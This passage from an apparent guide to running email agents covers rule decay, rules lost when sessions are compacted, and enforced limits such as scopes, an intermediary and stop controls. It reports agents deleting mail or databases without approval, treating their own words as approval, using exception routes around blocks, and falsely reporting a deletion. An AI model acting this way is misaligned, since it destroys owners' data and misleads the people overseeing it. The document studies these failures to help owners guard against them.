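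The data support a narrower conclusion, because Gamage reports results for each rule for only four of the models, and most of the decline is in the ban on bullet points. Mistral also became worse at avoiding code blocks, but it nearly always obeyed the bans on the first person and on the word "however", even at turn 25. Gemma 4 31B rarely broke any rule, however long the conversation. An agent also has more reason to use bullet points in a detailed report than to delete messages permanently in ordinary email work, and Gamage acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether prohibitions with real consequences weaken at the same rate.

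Another possible cause is that once a model has used bullet points, it copies them from its earlier replies, which stay in the conversation. Earlier replies help a model follow a requirement, since each correct one is a reminder, but a reply that obeys a prohibition contains no reminder of it. If this is what happened, an email agent that has archived one thread without asking could become more likely to archive the next without asking. That would be a reason to correct the first small violation promptly, though the experiment can't separate this effect from that of distance.

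Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions at regular intervals of at most seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and ten for Mistral. The main experiment did not test this, so the benefit is unproven, but it takes little effort because a harness can insert a few lines of text automatically.

### Two deleted databases

Qu and colleagues mention two incidents in which agents destroyed data outside the laboratory. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with a backup stored on the same volume. The agent in the PocketOS case ran the command without a confirmation prompt.

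Qu and colleagues don't record which written rule, if any, applied in either case, so it is unclear whether the agents ignored a clear ban or were never given one. The incidents are evidence that agents with enough access can destroy important data, but they provide little evidence about how well agents follow written rules.

Incidents like these can't be used to calculate a failure rate either, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing happened. Three wiped databases in a year could mean three failures in 10,000 sessions or three in 10 million. The reports are also biased towards serious damage. In AuthorizationBench, more than a third of the runs with unauthorised actions involved tasks where the action caused no direct harm, and few people would report such a case even if they noticed it. Incidents are more useful as a source of test cases, which is how Zhang and colleagues used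 theirs.

### How to word a rule

The experiments offer some guidance on wording, although researchers have tested only part of the usual advice.

The best-supported advice is to remove instructions that conflict with the prohibition. An owner who forbids the agent to archive client mail without asking should check its other instructions for lines such as "be proactive" or "don't stop until the inbox is empty". Because such lines are easy to miss, it also seems sensible to state which instruction takes priority, though none of these experiments tested this. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* found that telling the agent to document its own actions reduced violations when no user was present. In one of three models, this worked as well as having a user question each step. Before each bulk action, an email agent could similarly note which approval it is relying on.

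A rule that forbids an action should also give the agent a permitted alternative. An agent told "never delete anything" has no obvious way to finish clearing a full inbox, but one told to "label it 'to delete' and leave it where it is" can complete the work. Agents in the office tasks, which could set an item aside, never broke their rule, while those in the other experiment, which had no permitted way to finish, broke theirs in at least 40 per cent of runs. The two experiments also used different tasks and instructions, so the contrast is suggestive at best. A proper test would give the same agent the same rule with and without the alternative.

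The evidence for naming a specific operation in a prohibition is also indirect. "Never empty the trash" gives the model a definite rule to check a tool call against, unlike "Be careful with my email." Lim and Neo's explicit prohibition stopped two of their three models, and the prohibition in the office tasks concerned a particular tool, but neither experiment compared its prohibition with a vaguer one.

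Exceptions can weaken a prohibition. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents most often broke rules by using a procedure meant for exceptional cases after the normal route was blocked. This accounted for 52 of the 178 runs that were judged in detail. "Don't send anything without asking unless it's urgent" would give an email agent a similar way around the rule, because many senders describe their messages as urgent. An owner who needs an exception could limit it to named people or a particular kind of message.

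Agents may be especially unreliable at following numerical limits written in their instructions. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark that imposes several constraints on an agent's use of tools, every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks. Limits on the number of tool calls were a common source of errors. A harness can count messages exactly, so there is little reason to rely on the model to keep to a limit such as fifty messages.

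A rule for the trash that follows this advice might read:

> Never permanently delete a message or empty the trash, even if I ask you to clear the inbox. If a message looks unwanted, label it "to delete" and leave it where it is. If you can't finish without breaking this rule, stop and tell me what is left.

For some prohibitions, a written rule is the only practical option. An owner might tell the agent not to reveal to anyone outside the company that Priya is leaving. A harness can hold outgoing mail or block certain addresses, but it has no simple way to recognise that an offer to "introduce you to Priya's replacement" gives the news away. The agent's model can usually recognise this. Even if it misses one case in fifty, the owner is much better off than with no rule, and can still read the drafts that matter most. In contrast, software can enforce the ban on emptying the trash every time,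 because it only has to block a single command.

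## How written rules are lost when a long session is summarised

Summer Yue attributed her agent's behaviour to compaction, the summarising of a long session, which she said had removed her instruction. Three studies from 2026 show how often summaries lose such rules and what agents do afterwards.

### What happens when the context fills up

The harness counts tokens, the word fragments in which a model processes text, as the session goes on. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* gives 90 per cent of the context window as its agents' default threshold for compacting. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, OpenClaw also compacts near the limit, as well as when the model returns an error because the text no longer fits.

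An agent reading an inbox can reach that point quickly. In one test mailbox, 460 emails came to about 157,000 tokens, or roughly 340 each. At that average, about 340 emails fill 90 per cent of a 128,000-token window, and about 2,600 fill 90 per cent of a million-token window. The agent's own output also takes up space, so in practice it takes fewer emails.

The harness then sends the conversation to a model with instructions to summarise it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) reproduce the prompt they used in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Under this prompt, the summary should cover what was done, what is in progress, which files are changing, what comes next and which decisions mattered. It should also include "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". The harness then starts a fresh context with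 the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

OpenClaw also keeps the latest part of the conversation word for word, by default about 20,000 tokens, or roughly 60 emails. The full history stays on disk, but the model no longer receives it. An instruction the owner gave 200 emails ago reaches the model only if the summary includes it.

In the tests reported in *Lost in Context Compaction*, models summarised 100,000 tokens in about 350 to 860 tokens, and their summaries of much shorter conversations were nearly as long. The invented example below shows how this can affect an inbox session.

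| | In the conversation | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Go through my inbox and suggest what to archive" | Archive newsletters, promotions and old notifications |
| Condition | "Don't move anything until I say so" | (missing) |
| Progress | 280 of 460 messages read, 112 suggested | 280 of 460 messages read, 112 identified |
| Next step | Show the owner the full list | Read the other 180, then archive |

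The progress line is accurate, and an agent could continue smoothly from this summary, but it would archive 112 messages that nobody had approved.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) attributes the loss to the summary's purpose. A standing rule is old, isn't part of the current step, and competes for space with details the agent needs next. Salle and colleagues similarly suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition, though not correctly. They add that an agent can often recover other lost details by rereading its files. An email agent can search the mailbox for messages it has already archived, but nothing there shows that the owner wanted to approve the archiving first.

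Summaries are also more likely to lose rules given early in the session. In one set of tests in *Lost in Context Compaction*, the summary kept a rule 36 per cent of the time when the user had given it in the first message, 57 per cent when it came halfway through and 80 per cent when it was in the latest message. People usually give their conditions at the start, along with the task.

### Yue's case as an experiment

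*Lost in Context Compaction* recreated Yue's situation with the 460-email mailbox. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download in 2025. It had to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, with the condition "don't act until I tell you to". The harness did not block it from moving messages to the trash. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it once, and a scripted user used a phrase such as "Keep going" to tell the agent to continue, but never approved a deletion.

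The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted at least one email in 30 of 100 sessions. According to the published totals, it did so in 28 of the 75 sessions (37 per cent) where the summary had dropped the condition, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) where the summary had kept it.

These figures are less certain than 100 sessions would suggest, because the sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued five times. The 25 sessions that kept the condition came from five summaries. There were no deletions before compaction, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a deletion rate as high as 14 per cent. Some of the increase after compaction could also come from the length of the session, since no group continued without compaction.

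A further comparison suggests that length did not cause all of the deletions. The researchers repeated the 100 continuations from the same summaries and mailbox state, but had the scripted user restate the condition in the first message after compaction. This reduced the number of sessions in which the agent deleted mail from 30 to 13.

### From a lost rule to a broken one

Chen tested the link on more models. Each of nine tasks sets a rule, fills the conversation with other work and ends with a request that the rule forbids. In one, the rule prohibits sending email outside the company, and the request is to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Chen ran seven models under seven conditions, for 1,323 runs in total.

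No model broke the rule when it was in the full conversation. After compaction, the models broke it in 30 per cent of runs, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The rate rose by 50 percentage points for ordinary company policies, but by only 6 for safety norms such as not revealing a customer's social security number, which models tend to respect without being told. Most of an owner's rules about email resemble the company policies, since nothing in a model's training would lead it to leave one particular client's mail in the inbox.

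For five of the models, Chen had another model check whether each unprotected summary still contained the rule. The agents broke the rule in 38 per cent of the 315 runs where the summary had lost it, and in none of the 90 runs where the summary had kept it. The 38 per cent is close to the 37 per cent in the inbox experiment, but this is probably a coincidence because the tasks were so different.

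Chen also edited some summaries by hand. An agent running GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs when Chen removed it from the summary, and in none when Chen put it back. The agent also followed the rule in a long conversation that the harness hadn't compacted. For these tasks at least, the violations happened because the rule was missing from the summary.

The model that writes the summary can affect rule-breaking more than the model that runs the agent. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 per cent of runs when it continued from its own summary, and in 53 per cent when it continued from one by DeepSeek. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the other pairings showed a similar pattern. Both Docker and OpenClaw let the owner assign summaries to a separate model, which Docker notes is usually cheaper and faster. An owner who does this to save a little money could make the agent more likely to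 break their rules.

Chen's overall rate of 30 per cent comes from summaries with a tight word limit, so it doesn't predict the rate in everyday use. When summaries could use 300 words, 88 per cent of them kept the rule and agents broke it in 7 per cent of runs. With a limit of 15 words, 23 per cent kept the rule and agents broke it in 28 per cent of runs. But repeated compaction raises the rate, and after four rounds agents broke the rule in 78 per cent of runs.

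### How many rules survive

The broadest test in *Lost in Context Compaction* placed 15 rules in long conversations involving chat, tool use or online research. One rule was to draft emails but never send them, and another was to use metric units. Across eight compaction methods, the summaries kept an average of 17 per cent of the rules.

That average covers a wide range. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 per cent of the rules in the research sessions and 7 per cent in the chats. Two of the eight methods didn't use a model to write a summary, and they kept almost none of the rules. Without those two, the average is about 23 per cent. Most of the other methods used fairly small models, so it was unclear whether the best models would do better.

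Salle and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex on rebuilding an existing program from scratch, a task that takes hours. The instructions contain three rules against cheating: write an original implementation, don't copy the existing program, and don't use the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule can rarely be recovered.

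Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 of the three rules, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. These differences may exaggerate the rise in omissions over time. Across the study's benchmarks, the GPT models summarised far more often than Opus when the harness triggered summaries early, so the later summaries in the average probably came mostly from the models that omitted more rules.

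For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, task scores barely changed with how often the harness compacted the session, so someone judging these agents by their results couldn't have told that the rules were gone. Similarly, an owner who finds a tidy inbox can't tell from it whether the agent still had its rules. The study can't show whether losing the rules led to more cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

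Results from records of real work are more encouraging. In 44 coding sessions between people and agents, summaries kept 81 per cent of the 269 instructions still in force. They lost only 6 per cent of instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone.

The gap between 17 and 81 per cent is probably partly because the users' instructions concerned the task at hand, whereas a rule about metric units has little to do with most conversations. The models also differed. An instruction to suggest deletions without carrying them out concerns the task, but it also limits how the agent may do it. For a current model, an estimate that around one in three such instructions is lost at a single compaction seems more realistic than either average.

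### Why a reminder left 13 deletions and pinning left none

Chen also tested a remedy called pinning. The harness stores the rule separately, exempts it from compaction and inserts it word for word after each summary. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in any run. The inbox experiment used a similar method, restating the rule after compaction, but the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions.

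The number of opportunities to fail could explain much of the difference. Chen's agents made one decision each, about a forbidden request. The inbox agent still had at least 170 emails to go through, and a single deletion counted as a failure. If it had a one in 1,200 chance of deleting each email, about 13 in 100 sessions would fail. Chen's 189 runs with pinning would probably not have revealed an error that rare.

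The rules were also worded differently. A ban on sending email outside the company has no exceptions, whereas "don't act until I tell you to" expires once the user gives permission. An agent could mistake "Keep going" for that permission. In one of the 13 failures, the agent itself wrote a statement that resembled approval and then deleted an email. In another, it called the delete command at the same time as it asked for confirmation, and eventually deleted eight messages.

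The summary may also have made the reminder less effective. In the session that *Lost in Context Compaction* reproduces in detail, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. For an agent continuing from such a summary, the condition that it wait conflicts with the task as described. Agents break rules more often when following them would hinder the task, even when the rules are still in view. A harness that restores the condition should therefore also restore the owner's original request.

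The model could be a factor too, since the inbox experiment used only gpt-oss-120b and Chen used newer models. Nobody has tried pinning on the inbox task, so the published results can't separate these explanations.

### Keeping the rule in the context

The easiest remedy is to put the rule in the system prompt. In a separate test with three models, Chen gave the same rule through different channels before compaction. Violations didn't increase when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but they rose by 50 points when it was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool's output.

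Owners may be surprised that a rule they saved to a memory file to make it last can still be lost when a session is summarised. The rule is safe if the harness loads the file into the system prompt. If the agent read the file during the conversation, the harness summarises that copy along with the rest of the text.

In OpenClaw, the owner can write the rule in AGENTS.md, one of the workspace files that go into the system prompt. The rule should be general enough to cover an account they connect later, for example "before you archive or delete mail in bulk, show me the list and wait until I approve it". OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes one exception, a setting called `lightContext`, which is off by default. It makes the agent's periodic background runs cheaper by skipping the workspace files, so those runs would start without the rule.

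OpenClaw can also reinsert chosen sections of AGENTS.md after each compaction, which puts a second copy of the rules close to the agent's next action. The setting is `postCompactionSections`, and the current documentation says the feature is off unless this is set. Older guides may say otherwise, because the software inserted two sections by default, "Session Startup" and "Red Lines", when *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable* (efe-arv and jalehman, March 2026) let owners choose the sections.

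An owner who turns the feature on should check that the names in the setting match the headings in the file, because the March version of the software inserted nothing if it found no match. That version also cut the inserted text off after 3,000 characters, which could remove the end of a long list of rules, so the important ones belong at the top.

OpenClaw's other precautions protect rules less. Before compacting, it reminds the agent to save important notes to memory, but the agent may not treat a rule from the chat as important. In one mode, it also checks the finished summary for required headings, unanswered requests and exact identifiers, but not for standing prohibitions. The owner can also turn on a notice, off by default, that appears when compaction starts and finishes, which would at least show them when to repeat an instruction.

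None of the AGENTS.md settings would have preserved Yue's instruction, because she typed it into the chat. Wording can help such instructions a little. In one test, calling the rule "an important constraint" raised the share of summaries that kept it from 24 to 38 per cent. Repeating a rule also helped, mostly in the first ten repetitions. Asking specifically for the user's constraints in the summarising prompt helped more, but even then, the better of two models kept only 38 per cent of them in the chats.

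Pinning can cover instructions from the chat if a developer builds it into the harness. In Chen's tests it added only about 47 tokens per rule and didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99 per cent of permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90 per cent when it was just part of the conversation. But the harness can pin only explicit wording, so pinning doesn't help with a limit the owner implied but never stated. Hostile text in an email can also cause a summary to omit a rule, or lead an agent to treat a pinned rule as withdrawn by the owner.

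Someone still has to choose which sentences to pin. *Lost in Context Compaction* automates this with an extractor, a small model that checks each user message for lasting instructions. The extractor adds a one-sentence version of each instruction it finds to a list, and the harness attaches the list to every summary. The list included between 90 and 95 per cent of the rules in the three kinds of conversation. For rules about what the agent may do, the average was 88 per cent. If an owner gave five such rules and the losses were independent, the chance of all five reaching the list would be only a little over half. Unlike a summary, the list doesn't lose more rules with each compaction.

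The extractor could miss an instruction like Yue's for another reason. Under its prompt, it ignores instructions for the current task and keeps only those that would still apply if the user raised an unrelated subject several messages later. "Don't action until I tell you to" arguably applies only to the current inbox task. This remains untested because the inbox experiment didn't include the extractor. For an email agent, a developer could change the prompt to keep every condition until its task is finished, though this would make the list longer.

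An owner can avoid the problem by keeping sessions too short to trigger compaction. At 340 tokens per email, a batch of 150 comes to about 51,000 tokens, roughly half the limit in the inbox experiment. The 460 emails would take four sessions, but a mailbox of 10,000 would take 67, which is too many to start by hand. A harness could open a new session for each batch and begin it with the owner's complete instruction. The agent wouldn't remember decisions from earlier batches unless the harness saved them, but the owner would get lists of suggestions short enough to read.

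## Enforcing limits outside the model

Even a rule that stays in every summary works only if the model follows it, so an owner should use enforced limits for the actions where a mistake would do the most harm. The mail service enforces some limits through the permissions it gives the agent. The harness can enforce others by blocking, delaying or recording the agent's tool calls.

### What account permissions can separate

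When an owner connects an agent to a mailbox, the mail service prompts them to approve one or more permission scopes. Each scope allows a fixed set of operations, and the service rejects any request outside the approved scopes. The table shows the main scopes for Gmail and Microsoft mailboxes, taken from Google's and Microsoft's current lists.

| Scope | Read | Draft | Send | Archive or label | Trash | Delete permanently |
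|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail: `gmail.readonly` | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gmail: `gmail.send` | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gmail: `gmail.compose` | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | No | No | Drafts only |
| Gmail: `gmail.modify` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Drafts only |
| Gmail: full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft: `Mail.Read` | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
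| Microsoft: `Mail.Send` | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft: `Mail.ReadWrite` | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Archiving a Gmail message means changing its labels, which Google allows only with the `gmail.modify` scope or full access. That scope also lets an agent send messages and, according to Google, trash them. An owner therefore can't use permissions alone to let an agent archive mail without also letting it trash and send mail. The narrower `gmail.labels` scope covers creating and editing labels, not applying them to messages, so even an agent that only applies labels needs `gmail.modify`.

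Gmail has no scope that allows drafting but not sending, since `gmail.compose` permits both. An owner who wants an agent to write drafts but not send them must enforce that limit outside Gmail's scopes.

Microsoft's `Mail.ReadWrite` permission lets an agent draft replies but not send them. According to Microsoft, it also allows permanent deletion. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Permanently Remove Mailbox Items with the Graph API* (2025) points out that the service doesn't require confirmation or report whether the deletion succeeded. So for an agent that archives mail, Google's permissions can rule out permanent deletion of messages, but not sending or trashing. Of these three actions, Microsoft's can rule out only sending.

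An application with `Mail.ReadWrite` can currently change the text of received emails. From 31 December 2026, Microsoft will require a higher permission and an administrator's consent to change the subject, body or recipients of received mail, according to its *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention deletion, so an agent without the higher permission will presumably still be able to delete those emails.

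Companies should also check which version of a Microsoft permission they are granting. The "delegated" version of `Mail.ReadWrite` covers the mailbox of the person who signed in, while the "application" version covers every mailbox in the organisation unless an administrator restricts it to particular ones.

An owner can lose the protection of a narrow scope without noticing. Google's *Restricted Scopes* classifies any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3, the protocols of ordinary mail programs, as full access. An agent that reaches Gmail through such a program may therefore have permission to delete mail permanently, even if its owner only wanted it to sort newsletters.

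Withholding the separate settings scope, `gmail.settings.basic`, stops the agent from getting around a deletion ban by creating a filter that trashes incoming mail. The agent can still mark messages as spam, because Gmail treats spam as a label.

Read-only access is the strictest limit that still leaves an agent useful. In *Email triage agent*, a published recipe, the agent sorts unread messages into "now", "later", "reference" and "trash" and gives a one-sentence reason for each. The owner does everything else by hand. This agent can't lose any mail, though it can still list an urgent message under "trash". Archiving 60 newsletters a day by hand, at five seconds each, takes the owner five minutes, which is much of the time an agent might have saved.

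The recipe also warns that a product update may request broader scopes when the owner signs in again, so the owner needs to read the consent screen each time. Its limit of 50 messages per run is less secure than its read-only access because the limit is only a written rule in the prompt.

### Leaving out the delete tool

The harness can execute only the tool calls its developer has implemented. If it has no command for permanent deletion, a model that tries to call one gets an error. Leaving the command out takes little effort and is especially useful for Microsoft mailboxes, where permissions can't block permanent deletion.

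An agent without a delete tool may still be able to delete mail with a more general tool. In Gmail, trash is a label, so a tool that can set any label can trash a message. In Microsoft mailboxes, the "move" command can send mail straight to the folder for purged items. *Access denied error when trying to move a specific message* (jonas, 2022) describes a program that did this with every email it tried except one. An agent is safer with narrow tools, such as "archive" and "add one of these labels", than with a tool that can set any label or move mail to any folder.

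In *Triaging Gmail with Claude Subagents*, Poehnelt, an engineer at Google, describes how he divided the sorting of his own Gmail among several agents in Claude Code, each with a short list of permitted commands. The agent that checks for phishing has three commands, all for retrieving information, and the agent that applies labels can't read the text of messages. Before each command, the harness runs a hook, a piece of code that blocks the command if it isn't on that agent's list. As described, the lists don't restrict which labels a command can change, so the labelling agent could probably still archive a message by removing its inbox label.

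### An intermediary that checks each change

An intermediary is a program that sits between the agent and the mail service. It holds the account's credentials, so the agent can change mail only by sending requests to the intermediary. Because the intermediary is ordinary code, it can enforce rules that Gmail's permissions can't, such as allowing an agent to archive mail but not to trash or send it.

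The pseudocode below handles requests to change mail. The limits of 20 messages are only examples.

```
change_mail(operation, items):
    messages = every message in items, including whole threads

    if operation is "delete":
        operation = "label 'to delete' and archive"
    if operation is not on the allowed list:
        return "not available"

    total = count(messages) + unapproved changes in the past hour
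    if operation always needs approval, or total > 20:
        if the owner has not approved this operation on these messages:
            save the request and show it to the owner
            return "waiting for approval"

    for each group of up to 20 messages:
        wait until the limit of 20 messages a minute allows it
        if the owner has pressed stop:
            return "stopped by the owner"
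        save the messages' current labels in the log
        carry out the operation
    return "done: " + operation
```

Suppose the agent asks to delete 300 threads of old promotions. When a program trashes a thread, Google also trashes every message in it, so the intermediary has to count messages rather than threads, and it finds 412. It replaces "delete" with "label 'to delete' and archive", which is on the allowed list. Since 412 is over 20 and the owner hasn't approved anything, it saves the request without changing the mailbox, shows it to the owner and returns "waiting for approval".

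The owner reviews the list, removes 12 messages from an airline they are about to fly with, and approves the other 400. The intermediary runs the saved request on those 400 at 20 a minute. Five minutes later, the owner remembers that one of the shops still owes them a refund and presses stop. The intermediary has archived 100 messages by then. It doesn't start on the next group, and the log contains the labels it needs to put all 100 back.

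The agent can't get past the check by claiming to have approval, because the intermediary consults its own record. Splitting the job into forty requests of ten doesn't work either, because the total includes the agent's other unapproved changes from the past hour. Replacing "delete" with a reversible action, instead of just refusing it, gives the agent a permitted way to finish the task. The final line reports what the intermediary actually did, so that the agent doesn't tell the owner the messages are gone.

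Some companies sell intermediaries as a service. OpenWork Labs' *Move a Gmail message to trash* documents a command that trashes one message at a time and requires the user's explicit confirmation. Such a requirement is an enforced limit only if the service itself checks that the user confirmed. An agent can also call the command 400 times, so handling one message per call doesn't cap the total number trashed.

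### Caps, delays and a log

A per-minute cap limits the damage to roughly the cap multiplied by the time it takes somebody to intervene. If the cap is 20 messages a minute and the owner reacts within five minutes, they have about 100 messages to restore. If the agent starts at midnight and the owner wakes up at eight, they have 9,600. The agent therefore also needs a limit over a longer period. With the pseudocode's limit of 20 unapproved changes an hour, it could change at most 160 messages in the same eight hours.

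Caps mostly hinder large jobs that the owner wants done. At 20 messages a minute, clearing 40,000 old promotions would take more than 33 hours. The owner can raise the cap for a list they have checked, or archive the messages themselves in Gmail.

The harness can delay outgoing mail by holding it in a queue, where the owner can cancel it. Google and Microsoft each offer a scope that allows only sending, so the queue can use that scope while the agent works with credentials that don't allow sending.

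The harness should report a queued email to the model as queued, not sent, or the agent may tell someone to look for a message that hasn't left yet. A lost connection can also make it unclear whether an email went out, and retrying could then send it twice. OpenWork Labs tells agents never to retry automatically when it's unclear whether a change succeeded, and this seems a sensible rule for the queue as well.

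To reverse the agent's changes, the owner needs a record of what the mailbox looked like before. Google returns an empty reply to a bulk label change, so the intermediary has to look up each message's labels in advance and save them with the message ID. To undo a batch, it restores the saved labels, but it should skip any message whose labels have changed again since the batch ran, because the owner may have moved that message on purpose.

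The log requires an extra lookup for each message, but that is worth it to be able to restore hundreds at once. The log can restore a permanently deleted message only if it has kept a full copy, which would mean storing private mail in a second place.

### Stopping an agent that is already running

A chat message is a poor emergency stop because the model has to process it, and the model isn't running while the harness executes a tool call. Yue's orders may have waited in a queue, or they may have reached the model and had no effect.

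A working stop is a signal that the harness itself checks before every tool call. It can be a button in the app or a reserved word in the chat. A button is safer, because someone in a panic may not type the exact word.

Checking between tool calls doesn't help if a single call does all the damage. If a loop like the one Yue's agent described runs inside one terminal command, the harness doesn't reach its next check until the loop has ended. So the harness must also be able to kill a running command, as Yue eventually did by hand. The intermediary in the example avoids most of this problem by checking for a stop before each group of 20 messages.

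The harness could also crash, or be running on a computer the owner can't reach. The owner then needs a way to stop the agent at the mail service, by revoking its access to the account. Closing the app may not end that access. Microsoft says its `offline_access` permission, for example, lets an app continue to see and change data when nobody is using it. In a Google account, the owner can find the connected apps in the security settings, as *Email triage agent* explains, and can do so from a phone. If Yue's agent was connected in this way, revoking its access might have been quicker than running to her Mac mini.

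Revoking access may not work instantly, because some services keep accepting temporary credentials until they expire. It also doesn't stop the agent from reaching mail by another route, such as a mail program with its own saved password. If outgoing mail is waiting in a delay queue with separate credentials, stopping that mail requires freezing the queue too.

### Other routes to the same effect

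Yue's agent trashed her mail through terminal commands, so leaving a delete tool out of its harness would probably not have stopped it. An agent with general command-line access can write a script, open another mail program or change files that the harness depends on.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent's inability to delete an email led to a worse outcome. In the study, OpenClaw agents had their own email accounts and unrestricted use of a command line, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses. One researcher, who wasn't the owner of the agent she was talking to, emailed it a secret and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email because nobody had finished setting one up. When she kept asking, it suggested resetting its entire email setup. She agreed, then confirmed when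 it checked again, and it wiped the setup.

The agent lost access to its email, and its owner had to reinstall everything. It had also failed to do what she asked. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the message still on the mail provider's server.

The missing tool protected the message, but only by accident. The agent had no harmless alternative to offer, such as labelling the message for its owner to delete, and nothing prevented it from trying something more drastic. It asked for confirmation twice, but from someone with no authority to give it, so a harness that handles approvals should accept them only from the owner's account. Because the agent's report was false, the owner also has good reason to rely on the harness's log rather than the agent's account of what it did. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and didn't measure how often they happen,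 so we can't tell from this case how likely such a failure is in ordinary use.

An intermediary can't enforce limits if the agent can bypass it. If both run under the same user account on the same computer, the agent may be able to read the saved credentials or edit the limits. The intermediary should therefore run under a separate account or on another machine, and no other program on the agent's computer should be signed in to the mailbox. The agents in the study could edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions, so they could have changed any limit stored there.

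If the agent needs some command-line access, a short list of permitted commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can anticipate every way of deleting a message. Even a permitted command can be unsafe if the agent can combine it with others. Poehnelt's hook blocks commands nested inside other commands and lets an agent pass a command's output only to tools that can't write files or run code.

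Incoming mail can carry hostile instructions, which may influence the model more than a written rule does. An enforced limit doesn't depend on the model following it. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the agent's permissions limit what such an attack can achieve.

### What enforcement costs, and what it can't decide

Most owners can choose a narrower scope in a minute, but building an intermediary takes programming skill. If someone spends four hours building and testing one, and each lost message would take an hour to deal with, as in the earlier examples, the intermediary has to prevent four losses to make up for the time spent on it. That seems worthwhile for an agent that will manage a busy inbox for years, but less so for one that sorts newsletters on weekends. An owner who can't program has to rely on the settings a product offers, so it makes sense to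 check whether the product can block individual actions before connecting a mailbox.

Claude Code fixes each agent's tools in advance, so Poehnelt had to divide his project among several agents to give each one only the tools it needed. As a result, the agents fetched the same emails more than once. He considers that this uses few resources, but says he would probably avoid building the project in Claude Code next time.

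His limits also did not enforce the order in which the agents ran. He wanted every email to go through the security check, on its own, before any other agent handled it. The hook controls only what each agent can do, so the order still depends on an instruction to the model. A developer could enforce it by having the hook reject any label change for a message that has no recorded security check, though they would have to build and maintain that extra rule.

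Enforced limits also block work that the owner wants done, such as sending a colleague the seven o'clock report while the owner is asleep. The owner can add an exception to the intermediary for that report and recipient. But each exception takes time to set up, and an owner who finds this tedious may eventually allow all mail to that colleague or switch the check off.

A larger problem is that permissions apply to operations, while many of an owner's rules concern what a message means. Neither Google nor Microsoft has a scope that limits archiving to unimportant mail. An intermediary can do a little better, because it can check facts about a message, such as who sent it, whether it has an attachment and whether the owner has ever written to that address. It cannot enforce "Never archive anything important", but it can enforce "Never archive mail from anyone I have written to". That rule would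 also stop the agent from archiving promotions from any shop the owner has emailed.

If the agent mistakes an email from a new landlord for an advertisement and tries to archive it, the intermediary allows the request because archiving is on the allowed list, only one message is affected, and no approval is required. The intermediary should allow it, because an agent that had to ask before archiving even one message would be of little use.

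## Testing the safeguards before and during use

An owner can test the safeguards by giving the agent chances to break them, first on a copy of the mailbox and then on real mail with reduced permissions. They should write down in advance what counts as a pass, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends in *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026). Otherwise, after putting time into setting up the agent, they will be tempted to explain away a failure. A pass might require the agent to carry out no forbidden action, leave every protected message alone, and stop within 30 seconds of being told to.

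### A copy of the mailbox at full size

The test account should hold as much mail as the real one, because the toy inbox that misled Yue was presumably too small to trigger compaction. The owner can export their mail and import it into a separate account.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing agents in conditions as close as possible to real use, but weighing this against the risk of too early giving them tools that affect the real world. Testing with copies of real emails carries this risk because the links in them still work. An agent that follows an unsubscribe link in a copied email may unsubscribe the owner's real address. The test harness should block web access and outgoing mail, and record what the agent tried to send.

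Even a large mailbox may not fill a large context window often enough for the test. With a million-token window, ten compactions take about 26,000 emails, or about 2,600 each. If the harness lets the owner lower the compaction threshold to 160,000 tokens, ten compactions take about 4,700 emails.

Salle and colleagues varied the threshold in this way. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average at 160,000 tokens, compared with two or fewer at 380,000. A low threshold can make an agent seem worse at its job than it is. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at replicating research papers with a threshold of 160,000 tokens, and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. At least one run should therefore use the normal threshold.

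### Planted messages and near-twins

Before the run, the owner adds messages that the agent must not touch, such as an unpaid bill from an unfamiliar address or a landlord's question that needs an answer by Friday. A few should pressure the agent, for instance with an urgent demand to forward an invoice. The owner saves each planted message's ID and labels, and a short script compares them with the mailbox after the run.

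A script is more dependable here than a second model reading the log. When Salle and colleagues used a different model to judge which user instructions the summaries had lost, the share of instructions judged lost rose from 19 to 24.5 per cent.

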